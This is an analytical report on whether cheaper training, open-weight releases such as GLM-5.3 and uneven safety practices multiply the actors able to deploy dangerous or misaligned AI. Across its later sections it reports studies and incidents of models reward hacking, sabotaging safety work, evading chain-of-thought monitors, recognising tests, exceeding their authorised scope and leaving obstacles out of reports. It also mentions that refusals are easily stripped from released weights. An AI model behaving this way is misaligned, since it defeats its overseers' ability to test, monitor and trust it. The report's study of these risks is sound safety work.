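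Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the conclusion depends on extending the curves across five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. But it relied on historical data, in which newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, so the effects of scale and design are hard to separate.

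If Gundlach and colleagues are right, large developers gain more from each new method than small ones do. Their result also makes the $13 million figure doubtful, because much of the historical threefold gain came from using Transformers at ever larger scales. Anyone repeating a present-day run is copying a model that is already a Transformer, so they can't get that part of the gain again. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, and not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. If algorithms improved no further, the billion-dollar run would still cost $354 million after three years.

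Recent experience does not fit that extreme. The models in MIRI's data date from 2023 to 2025, when nearly every leading language model was already a Transformer, yet the compute needed for a given score still fell quickly. Better training data may be one reason. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small-scale experiments. Most of the improvement came from the data, although they call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less. Some of the best-filtered datasets are free to download, so small developers can also benefit from any progress that comes from them.

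### Forecasts of the number of large models

Nobody publishes a count of the actors able to build dangerous AI, but there are counts of large models. Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models will have used more than 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP in training. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic. Lawmakers have used both thresholds. Kumar and Manning projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models. They divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions they saw between 2017 and 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

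| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. The forecasts start from a database of notable models, which misses obscure ones, so their medians are probably too low. Their intervals do not account for the missing models.

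Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028 with training compute within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. They find no clear trend in that number, although the 90% intervals stretch from 6 to 35. In their forecast, the number of models above any fixed compute threshold does keep rising, but its percentage growth slows. The median count above 10^25 FLOP grows by 71% in 2026 and by 41% in 2028, a rate that doubles the count every two years.

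These are counts of models, and one developer may release several in a year. But a state or company may also train a large model and never release it. Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, needed about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3, from the same year.

Counting models above a fixed compute threshold also understates how fast an ability spreads. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2028. That is below both of Kumar and Manning's thresholds, so their median forecast implies that more than 165 models could have enough compute for the ability, rather than 81.

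### From falling costs to more actors

How many actors a fall in cost adds depends on how many have budgets just below the old price. Suppose the number able to spend at least X dollars on a training run is

N(X) = K × X^(−α)

where K is a constant and α describes how quickly the number drops as the sum gets larger. If α is 1, ten times as many actors can spend $10 million as can spend $100 million. If α is 0.5, about three times as many can. When the cost of a given capability falls by a factor f in a year, the number able to afford it becomes

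K × (X/f)^(−α) = f^α × N(X)

so it is multiplied by f^α. In the notation of the break-even condition, g = α × ln f.

With hardware improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, f is about 4.2 if algorithms contribute a factor of 3, and about 8.5 if they contribute 6. The number of actors then doubles at these intervals:

| α | Cost falls 4.2-fold a year | Cost falls 8.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 4 months |
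| 0.5 | 12 months | 8 months |
| 0.25 | 23 months | 16 months |
| 0.1 | 4.8 years | 3.2 years |

If the number of actors doubles every two years, as in the earlier break-even example, and costs fall 4.2-fold a year, α is about 0.24. If α were 1, each developer would have to become twice as safe every six months to keep total risk from rising.

The value of α is unknown, but model counts allow a rough estimate. Kumar and Manning's database contained 54 models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2023, 19 above 10^24 and 4 above 10^25. If each model represented a different actor and compute were proportional to money, α would be about 0.45 between the lower two thresholds and 0.68 between the upper two. Both assumptions are doubtful. The database also omits many small models, which makes these estimates too low, while counting each small model from a large developer as another actor makes them too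 high.

There may not be a single α. Kumar and Manning found that models ten times as large get, as a group, about ten times as much training compute, which implies a similar number of models in each tenfold range of size. If budgets were distributed in the same way, with fifteen actors in each tenfold range, a 4.2-fold yearly fall in costs would add nine or ten capable actors every year instead of multiplying their number. Total hazard would then eventually fall if hazard per actor fell by any constant percentage each year, whereas under the power law hazard per actor has to fall faster than g.

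If every actor's budget also grows by a factor of r each year while costs fall by a factor of f, the number of actors able to afford a given capability is multiplied by (f × r)^α each year. An investment boom therefore speeds up the capability's spread, and a crash slows it.

Most people who could afford to build a dangerous AI system will never want to. They count as capable actors but have a hazard of zero, so adding more of them lowers the average hazard and leaves the total unchanged. Growth in the number of people who can afford such a system raises the total hazard only if some of the newcomers build and deploy one.

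### What could keep the number small

The high cost of training frontier models is one reason to expect that few actors will be able to build dangerous AI. According to Pilz and colleagues, AI companies' investments rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, over twenty times as much as GPT-3. Greater efficiency may even encourage such spending, as Epoch AI argues in an essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V3 model matched or beat Llama 3 405B, a leading open-weight model, with about a tenth of the compute. The methods behind V3 should also improve much larger models, which gives the richest laboratories a reason to spend more. Distillation, by contrast, mainly helps other developers catch up.

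Larger budgets at leading developers keep the frontier exclusive, but they don't make last year's capability more expensive. They lengthen the *diffusion lag*, the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading developer and its availability to a wider group. If costs fall 4.2-fold a year, a developer with $10 million can afford a capability that first cost $1 billion after 3.2 years, and one with $10,000 can afford it after about eight. If leaders also double their spending every two years, a capability that first appears four years from now will cost $4 billion at first, and the developer with $10 million will be able to afford it about 4.2 years later. That gives everyone about one more year to prepare before the capability spreads that far.

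Lack of talent could be a more lasting barrier, since money for compute is no use without people who know how to train a model. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. When developers keep their methods secret, outsiders have to rediscover them, hire people who know them or wait for a leak. Outsiders' costs can then fall well after the leader's do, but they probably still fall unless leading developers become much better at keeping secrets than they have been so far.

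Data can be scarce too, especially for specialised tasks. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on it, including on the simulated environments in which models practise tasks. A cost estimate based only on the compute for the final run leaves out this spending, as well as experiments and failed attempts. Kumar and Manning assume that at least 60% of AI compute goes to purposes other than training released models, mostly research and serving customers. So a newcomer with $13 million might well be unable to repeat the billion-dollar run even if the final run did cost that little. These other costs delay the newcomer by a few years if they fall along with the price of compute, but they may not fall at all if they consist largely of salaries or exclusive data.

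Finally, a finished model costs money to run. Reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, get more out of the same amount of training by using more compute per answer. Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that this improves a model about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. A cheap copy of a reasoning model can therefore be expensive to use, though that price is also falling. Puri reports that GPT-4.1 performed about as well as the original GPT-4 on many benchmarks at roughly a fifteenth of the price.

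If causing a catastrophe takes thousands of copies of a model working for months, the number of capable actors depends on how many can pay for the computation. Even someone who stole the model would need a large budget. But a misaligned system that could copy itself onto other people's computers would not be limited by its owner's budget.

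## What the release of model weights does to the number of actors and to safeguards

The growth rates above assume that every new actor pays to train a model. Newcomers skip that expense when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training that are needed to run it. Within days, the number of actors who can run the model under their own control rises from one to however many can pay for the computation.

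In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3, a language model that is unusually good at hacking. By 2 September, about three days after the weights came out, one set of compressed copies had been downloaded 74,544 times, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a technical article on the release. Not every download represents a new actor, because one person can download a model several times, automated systems also fetch copies, and most of these users probably wanted a cheap programming assistant. But even if only one download in fifty led to someone putting the model to serious use, that would be about 1,500 new actors.

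A developer can't take back model weights it has published. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch how customers use it, ban some of them, repair a weak safeguard and, in the worst case, withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options, because other people can copy the weights, share them and run them on private machines. If Z.ai found a dangerous hidden tendency in GLM-5.3, it could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone install it. Customers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company are also harder to cut off than customers of a closed model, because they can move to another host.

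The cost of computation still excludes some people, though it's not clear how many. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* estimates that running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes eight data-centre chips, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. At that rent, producing 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. This assumes that the machine writes a single stream of text, but such machines normally handle many requests at once. At the makers' advertised prices, a test run of 100 million tokens costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to AISI. Most of those tokens were probably text that the model read, which is cheaper than text it writes. A private operator would probably pay something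 between these figures, and a small company could afford even $8,422.

The break-even condition probably shouldn't count everyone who gets a released model as a separate actor, because most of them would be running the same model. Suppose five developers have a dangerous ability, and an open-weight model gives it to 5,000 actors five months later. If each actor counted separately, per-actor hazard would have to fall a thousandfold in those five months, halving about every fifteen days, to keep the aggregate hazard from rising. The first dangerous release would then more or less settle whether safety can keep up. Even if actors aren't counted separately, how soon such a release follows still matters, both because defenders need time to prepare and because it affects the growth in the number of people who might modify the model.

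### The lag between closed and open models

Epoch AI measures the lag on a general index, much like the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, while AISI measures it only for hacking. AISI gives the leading open-weight models the same tests as older closed ones, finds the closed model that each open-weight model matches, and compares their release dates.

| Measure | Open-weight models | Lag behind the closed frontier |
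|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | up to October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | since January 2026 | about 4 months |
| AISI, internal hacking tests | released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
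| AISI, simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | more than 7 months |

AISI's July 2026 comparison used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suit someone with no security background, such as a data analyst, and the hardest require at least ten years' experience. In the simulated attack, a model has to complete 32 steps to penetrate a company network of about twenty computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts.

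Only eight of the short tasks are at the expert level, and AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also lack active defenders. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The apparent narrowing since 2025 depends on a handful of models.

In 2025, open-weight models were three months behind on the general index but six to ten months behind at hacking. This may be because their developers tune them to familiar benchmarks, as Puri warned, which helps less on unfamiliar tests. If so, the general index understates the lag in dangerous abilities.

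All these figures measure the time from one release date to another. The diffusion lag, as defined earlier, starts when the capability first appears, and a developer may have a closed model for months before the public hears of it. The lag is therefore somewhat longer than the table suggests.

AISI acknowledged another limit of the July comparison. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps, so the comparison didn't show whether open-weight models would soon make similar ones.

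### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks while it finished security tests and strengthened the safeguards, giving only selected security partners access in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told the reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

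On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April but gave only to trusted defenders because it feared what attackers would do with it. In the main test, ExploitBench, a model is given flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and tries to write an exploit, a program that turns a flaw into a working attack. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be chance. On a second, internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded on none.

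By these measures, an ability that its first developer considered too dangerous for general release was available for anyone to download less than five months later. Kumari reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with twenty minutes of human attention.

Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge, because it sells access to closed models. Tom's Hardware points out that closed developers are losing customers to cheaper open-weight models and that Anthropic is considering a stock-market listing. Anthropic also chose the tests and supplied the model used for comparison.

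But others had reached similar conclusions. On 17 September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability, as quoted by Fasano and colleagues. The assessment put the model about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. CAISI has no product to sell, but it is an American agency assessing a Chinese rival, so it isn't wholly disinterested either.

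In October the security firm Irregular found a larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of the firm's thirteen multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The two sets of attacks were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an open-weight model can match the best closed models of April at writing exploits and still be well behind the best models of September at carrying out a whole attack.

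Open-weight models in general had not caught up either. Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, scored zero on Anthropic's internal test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome on any of 41 tasks in a joint American and British test. These results are reassuring about the typical open-weight model, but the number of capable actors depends on the best one, since everyone can download it.

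Z.ai's own account of the model, *GLM-5.3*, says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai had released in June, and that all its gains came from further training. Hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai had expected. Anyone with the June weights already had most of what was needed to build a much more dangerous model, and another group with enough skill and compute might have done the remaining training itself. A release can therefore add capable actors months later, as people learn how to get more out of the same weights.

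### What survives release

Refusal training is the least durable safeguard. AISI, NIST (2026) and Fasano and colleagues all report that people who hold a model's weights can remove or bypass its refusals with few resources. This is decisive for misuse but matters much less for misaligned deployment, because refusals restrict the deployer, and the logistics firm from the earlier example has no reason to remove them from its purchasing system.

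Other safeguards protect the deployer. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested resistance to agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the AI system reads, such as a web page. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded, although the model was less resistant than American closed models when testers kept refining their attacks. This resistance comes with the weights, and an honest deployer would want to keep it. But the deployer loses the maker's monitoring. A company that serves one model to a million customers can notice strange behaviour in a few accounts and correct it for everyone, while a thousand private deployers might each see one puzzling incident and never tell each other.

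Filtering hazardous material out of the training data may last longer than refusals, because anyone who downloads the model would have to teach it the missing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch without text relevant to biological weapons, then trying to restore the missing knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But they could still use hazardous information supplied with the question, for instance by a search tool. Anthropic reported a more modest effect in a 2025 experiment, in which filtering removed a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about weapons of mass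 destruction.

These models were small, and an attacker with a large budget could train for longer than the researchers did. Still, filtering seems the most promising safeguard for dangers that depend on specialised facts. Hacking, however, draws on general programming skill, and removing everything useful to a hacker would ruin the model as a programming assistant. GLM-5.3 also shows that a model can acquire much of the skill through practice, after the stage at which filtering applies. The abilities that would make a misaligned system dangerous, such as planning over long periods and operating computers, seem closer to hacking in this respect than to knowledge of pathogens.

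A developer can also test the worst case before releasing a model's weights. Before OpenAI published the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how they trained it further on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on security puzzles. Even then, it performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level that OpenAI classes as "High" risk. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have increased biological ability slightly. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

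That is a much better test than asking the finished model to misbehave and counting refusals. But it covers only the methods known when it is run, and later users may have better ones. The comparison with existing open-weight models is also a weak standard if every developer adopts it. Each could truthfully report that its release adds only a little to what is already available, yet the total after ten such releases could be large. The test also measured only how much harm people could do with the model on purpose, not whether the model would ever pursue aims of its own.

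### Many deployers, few attempts at alignment

That omission matters here because almost all the evidence about released weights concerns misuse. Each new holder of the weights adds a chance of disaster through misuse, because each has their own intentions. The risk of misaligned deployment depends instead on the system's aims, which come with the weights. A thousand firms could get a well-aligned model without doing any safety work if Z.ai aligned GLM-5.3 well, including firms that would never have done any, but they would all get the same defect if Z.ai aligned it badly.

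The Straits Times gives an example of such a defect. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce computer code from memory, and it repeatedly did so anyway, which let it arrive at correct answers while breaking the rules. Researchers call this *reward hacking*: a system achieves the result that earns a good score by means its developers didn't want. It's a mild fault, a long way from a plan to escape, but everyone who runs the model unchanged gets it. (Reuters had found at least 20 studies and evaluations by September that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents built on Chinese models. It found no evidence that any had independently escaped their operators' control, as agents at American companies had.)

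Actors who deploy the same released model unchanged share a single risk of misalignment. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is misaligned. If a thousand actors do this, the chance that any of them has a misaligned model is still 1%, as it was for the ten developers who shared one method. But if fifty of them retrain it, and each retraining has an independent 1% chance of making an aligned model misaligned, the chance that at least one actor ends up with a misaligned model rises to about 40%.

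Breaking even therefore requires a smaller fall in hazard than the thousandfold one it seemed to require. To estimate the chance that some system has the wrong aims, it's better to count the models that different groups have trained or substantially retrained than to count downloads, which are far more numerous.

Deployers still matter, because although the maker's work determines what a system is inclined to do, deployers largely determine how much damage it can cause. A flaw that appears only in rare circumstances is more likely to appear somewhere if a thousand firms use the model for a thousand purposes. Some of those firms will give it their bank passwords and unlimited network access, while others will keep it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to anything important. The maker of a closed model could withdraw it everywhere after the first serious incident, but once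 a model is released, each deployer has to hear about the incident, believe it and act.

### Whether retraining spoils alignment

How reassuring this is depends on what happens when people retrain a released model, as many do to teach it a company's products or a specialised task. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) by training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on ordinary collections of harmless instructions and answers. Afterwards both models complied with harmful requests more often, although nothing in the new data encouraged it. This shows that alignment can be fragile, but a model that refuses less often has not necessarily acquired an aim that its deployer didn't intend.

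Betley, Tan and colleagues came closer to that in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't tell the user about the flaws. The resulting model misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, claiming that AI should enslave humans and giving malicious advice. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Training on secure code had no such effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security lesson. The apparent intention behind the examples seems to have mattered more than the code.

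The secure-code result is reassuring for ordinary deployers, because it suggests that a firm that retrains a model on decent examples of its own work would probably preserve most of the model's original alignment, apart from some loss of refusals. But a firm with a million examples won't read them all, and it might not know that they include bad medical advice or careless code. Strange answers to survey questions are also weaker evidence of misalignment than harmful actions, since a model may say that AI should rule the world without acting on it.

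*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, did observe harmful actions. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, which made cheating easier to discover than it would normally be. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and receives a score, on tasks from Anthropic's real training where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other settings. When asked to help with the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case was a simple way to prevent most of the other misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

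Downloaders who don't know about this remedy won't apply it. Practice on scored tasks, which can damage a model's alignment, is also how Z.ai raised GLM-5.3's hacking ability so quickly. The actors most likely to push a released model over a dangerous threshold would probably use this kind of training. The thousands who merely run the model, or teach it to answer questions about their products, add much less to the risk. The number of actors in the more dangerous group is unknown and can't be inferred from download counts.

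## How safe each developer is, from the most careful to the least

The argument's second premise is that the hazard among the least careful actors falls more slowly than the number of capable actors grows. Testing this properly would require measuring the hazard at several developers over several years, and nobody has measured it at even one. But there is some evidence about the hazard's parts and about how much developers differ.

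### The parts of per-actor hazard

A misaligned deployment takes a misaligned system and a developer who puts it to use, either because nobody noticed the problem or in spite of it. Let m be the chance that a new system is misaligned badly enough to cause a catastrophe, u the chance that its developer fails to notice, and d the chance that a developer who has noticed deploys it anyway. If developers always deploy when they see no problem, the chance that a new system becomes a misaligned deployment is

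m × (u + (1 − u) × d)

The hazard per actor is roughly this figure multiplied by the number of new systems per year and by the chance that such a deployment ends in catastrophe.

If m is 10%, u is 20% and d is 5% for a careful developer, the chance is 2.4% per system. A careless developer might copy the careful one's training methods, and so have the same m, but test so little that u is 80% and worry so little about the results that d is 50%. Its chance is 9%. With the careful developer's tests, its chance would fall only to 6%, because it would still deploy half the systems it knew to be misaligned. If it deployed everything regardless, better tests wouldn't help at all. A training method that halved m would halve the chance for both developers.

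In Carlsmith's account of deployment decisions, u depends on the developer's beliefs about the system, and d on how it weighs the gains from deploying against the downsides. The downsides include unreliable products, lawsuits, fines, a ruined reputation, and danger to the decision-makers and their families. Few people would deploy a system they expected to kill them, but the developer keeps the profit while everyone shares the danger, and a single deployment may add only a little to that danger.

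Carlsmith imagines a laboratory with genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will design vaccines or win elections in exchange for food and entertainment. Their keepers know the chimpanzees would seize power if they got the chance. He thinks somebody would use them anyway in a pandemic. But an AI system that escapes during training reaches the world without anyone deciding to release it, so even a very low d gives no protection against it.

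### What the available evidence measures

| Evidence | What it measures | Relevance to the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' ratings of their own models | A company's overall judgement, in words | Covers m and u, but gives no number |
| Alignment tests | How often a model misbehaves in staged tasks | Suggests m, if the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it |
| Reward-hacking tests | How often a model cheats to get a good score | Suggests m, indirectly |
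| Grades for company practices | Disclosed tests, policies and research | Suggests u and d, indirectly |
| Refusal tests | How well a model resists users who want to do harm | Very little, since they concern misuse |

A model can pass every test and still misbehave often enough to cause a catastrophe. If it misbehaves at a rate p, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Passing a thousand tests therefore rules out only rates above 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

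Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, which he gives as the standard for nuclear reactors. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes him complaining that companies instead admit the risk could be one in ten or even one in three. Proving that a system meets his standard by testing alone would take about 300 million trials without a failure, each as varied as a year of real use. To meet the standard, a developer would have to understand why the system behaves well, as engineers understand why a reactor shuts down.

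### The most careful developers

Anthropic publishes a judgement of misalignment risk with its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability document released with the model in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. The company had already rated the alignment risk from a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, as "very low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, gives the same rating but adds that the risk is higher than for previous Sonnet models. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports that the risk from Opus 5 was also rated very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

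So the stated risk has gone up, though Anthropic has not necessarily become worse at alignment, since a more capable system can do more damage with the same defect. Still, the ratings don't show that the danger is falling at Anthropic, which has perhaps the best reputation for care of any developer.

An earlier rating is even less useful for measuring a trend. In May, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its card for Claude Opus 4.8 that catastrophic risks "remain low given our current mitigations", but that judgement also covered chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research.

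"Very low" is also vague. If it means one in a thousand per year, ten developers at that level have a combined hazard of about 1% a year, compared with 0.001% if it means one in a million.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the reasoning behind such a judgement. It draws on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and tests of the model's alignment. It also argues that the model could not have undermined those tests, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. That argument gets weaker as models improve, so a developer could keep the same training methods and tests and still have less reason to trust the results each year.

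OpenAI has published numbers that look more like a rate of improvement. It reran, in simulation, more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its programming tool. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, to see whether a model would exceed its authority when given a difficult or impossible task. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without additional safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

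The next two models don't continue the trend of halving the flags. If every new OpenAI model did, and if halving the flags meant halving the hazard, OpenAI's hazard would be falling fast enough to offset most of the growth rates estimated earlier.

Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score for staying within scope, although the tests may have differed. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

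Its alignment had not improved at the same rate. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when it is being tested. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

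Mowshowitz concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. His conclusion goes a little beyond the results, but they support his concern about u. If u rose from 20% to 30% at the careful developer in the example above, and nothing else changed, the chance of a misaligned deployment would rise from 2.4% to about 3.4% per system. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests.

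Carlsmith mentions a simple precedent from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was studying the evolution of digital organisms and wanted to stop them from reproducing faster. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's reproduction rate in an isolated environment and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing while in it. The test had selected for organisms that passed it, even though they had no intention of deceiving anyone.

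OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence about d, because the company found a problem in a valuable product and held it back. But OpenAI already had a strong model on sale, so it probably lost less than a firm with nothing else to sell would have. The public also rarely hears when a company finds a problem and releases the model anyway, so nobody can work out d from the known cases.

Outside tests also give reason to doubt that the careful developers are safe. AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

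None of this gives a value for s, the rate at which hazard per actor falls. At these companies it could be high, zero or negative. OpenAI's results include one large improvement, one apparent relapse and one model that was much the same, all within a few months. Anthropic's ratings have worsened slightly.

### The gap between companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of developers. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June and graded the companies on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0 points and a C 2.0. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the areas to get each company's overall score.

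| Company | Score | Grade, Summer 2026 | Grade, Winter 2025 | Existential safety, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F |

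The existential safety grade is the most relevant to misaligned deployment. It covers a company's strategy for controlling very capable systems, its monitoring of the systems it uses internally, its own safety research and its support for outside researchers. The leading companies get low grades, and all the others fail.

Some of the criticisms concern d directly. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. At xAI, the institute found no procedure linking a breach of the company's danger thresholds to its deployment decisions, so even excellent testing could leave those decisions unchanged.

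Of the eight companies in both editions, one improved, three kept the same grade and four got worse. OpenAI's lower grade may mean very little, because its score is only 0.02 below a C+. xAI and DeepSeek fell further. A D requires at least 1.0 point, so if the grade boundaries stayed the same, xAI lost at least 0.35 points in half a year and DeepSeek at least 0.53. In December 2025, Cumming had already described a growing divide between the top three companies and the rest.

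But the test changed slightly between the two editions. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on companies' responses to serious incidents and on military uses of AI, and one expert was new to the panel. For the first time, xAI also failed to return the institute's survey, so the experts had less information about it. Its lower grade could therefore reflect worse practices, greater secrecy or stricter marking. Half a year is also a short period for judging a trend.

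The institute is not a neutral examiner, because it has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of its graders share its concerns. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute lists among its projects. A company could reasonably decline to do either without being any more dangerous.

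Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build whatever safety controls they need. This argument is fair for safeguards against misuse but less convincing for misalignment, because customers who get the weights also get whatever aims the model has, and most cannot examine those aims.

A deeper problem with reading the scores as hazards is that the experts saw mainly what companies chose to publish. The institute admits it has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice. The overall score also covers watermarking, user privacy and other matters that have little to do with misaligned deployment.

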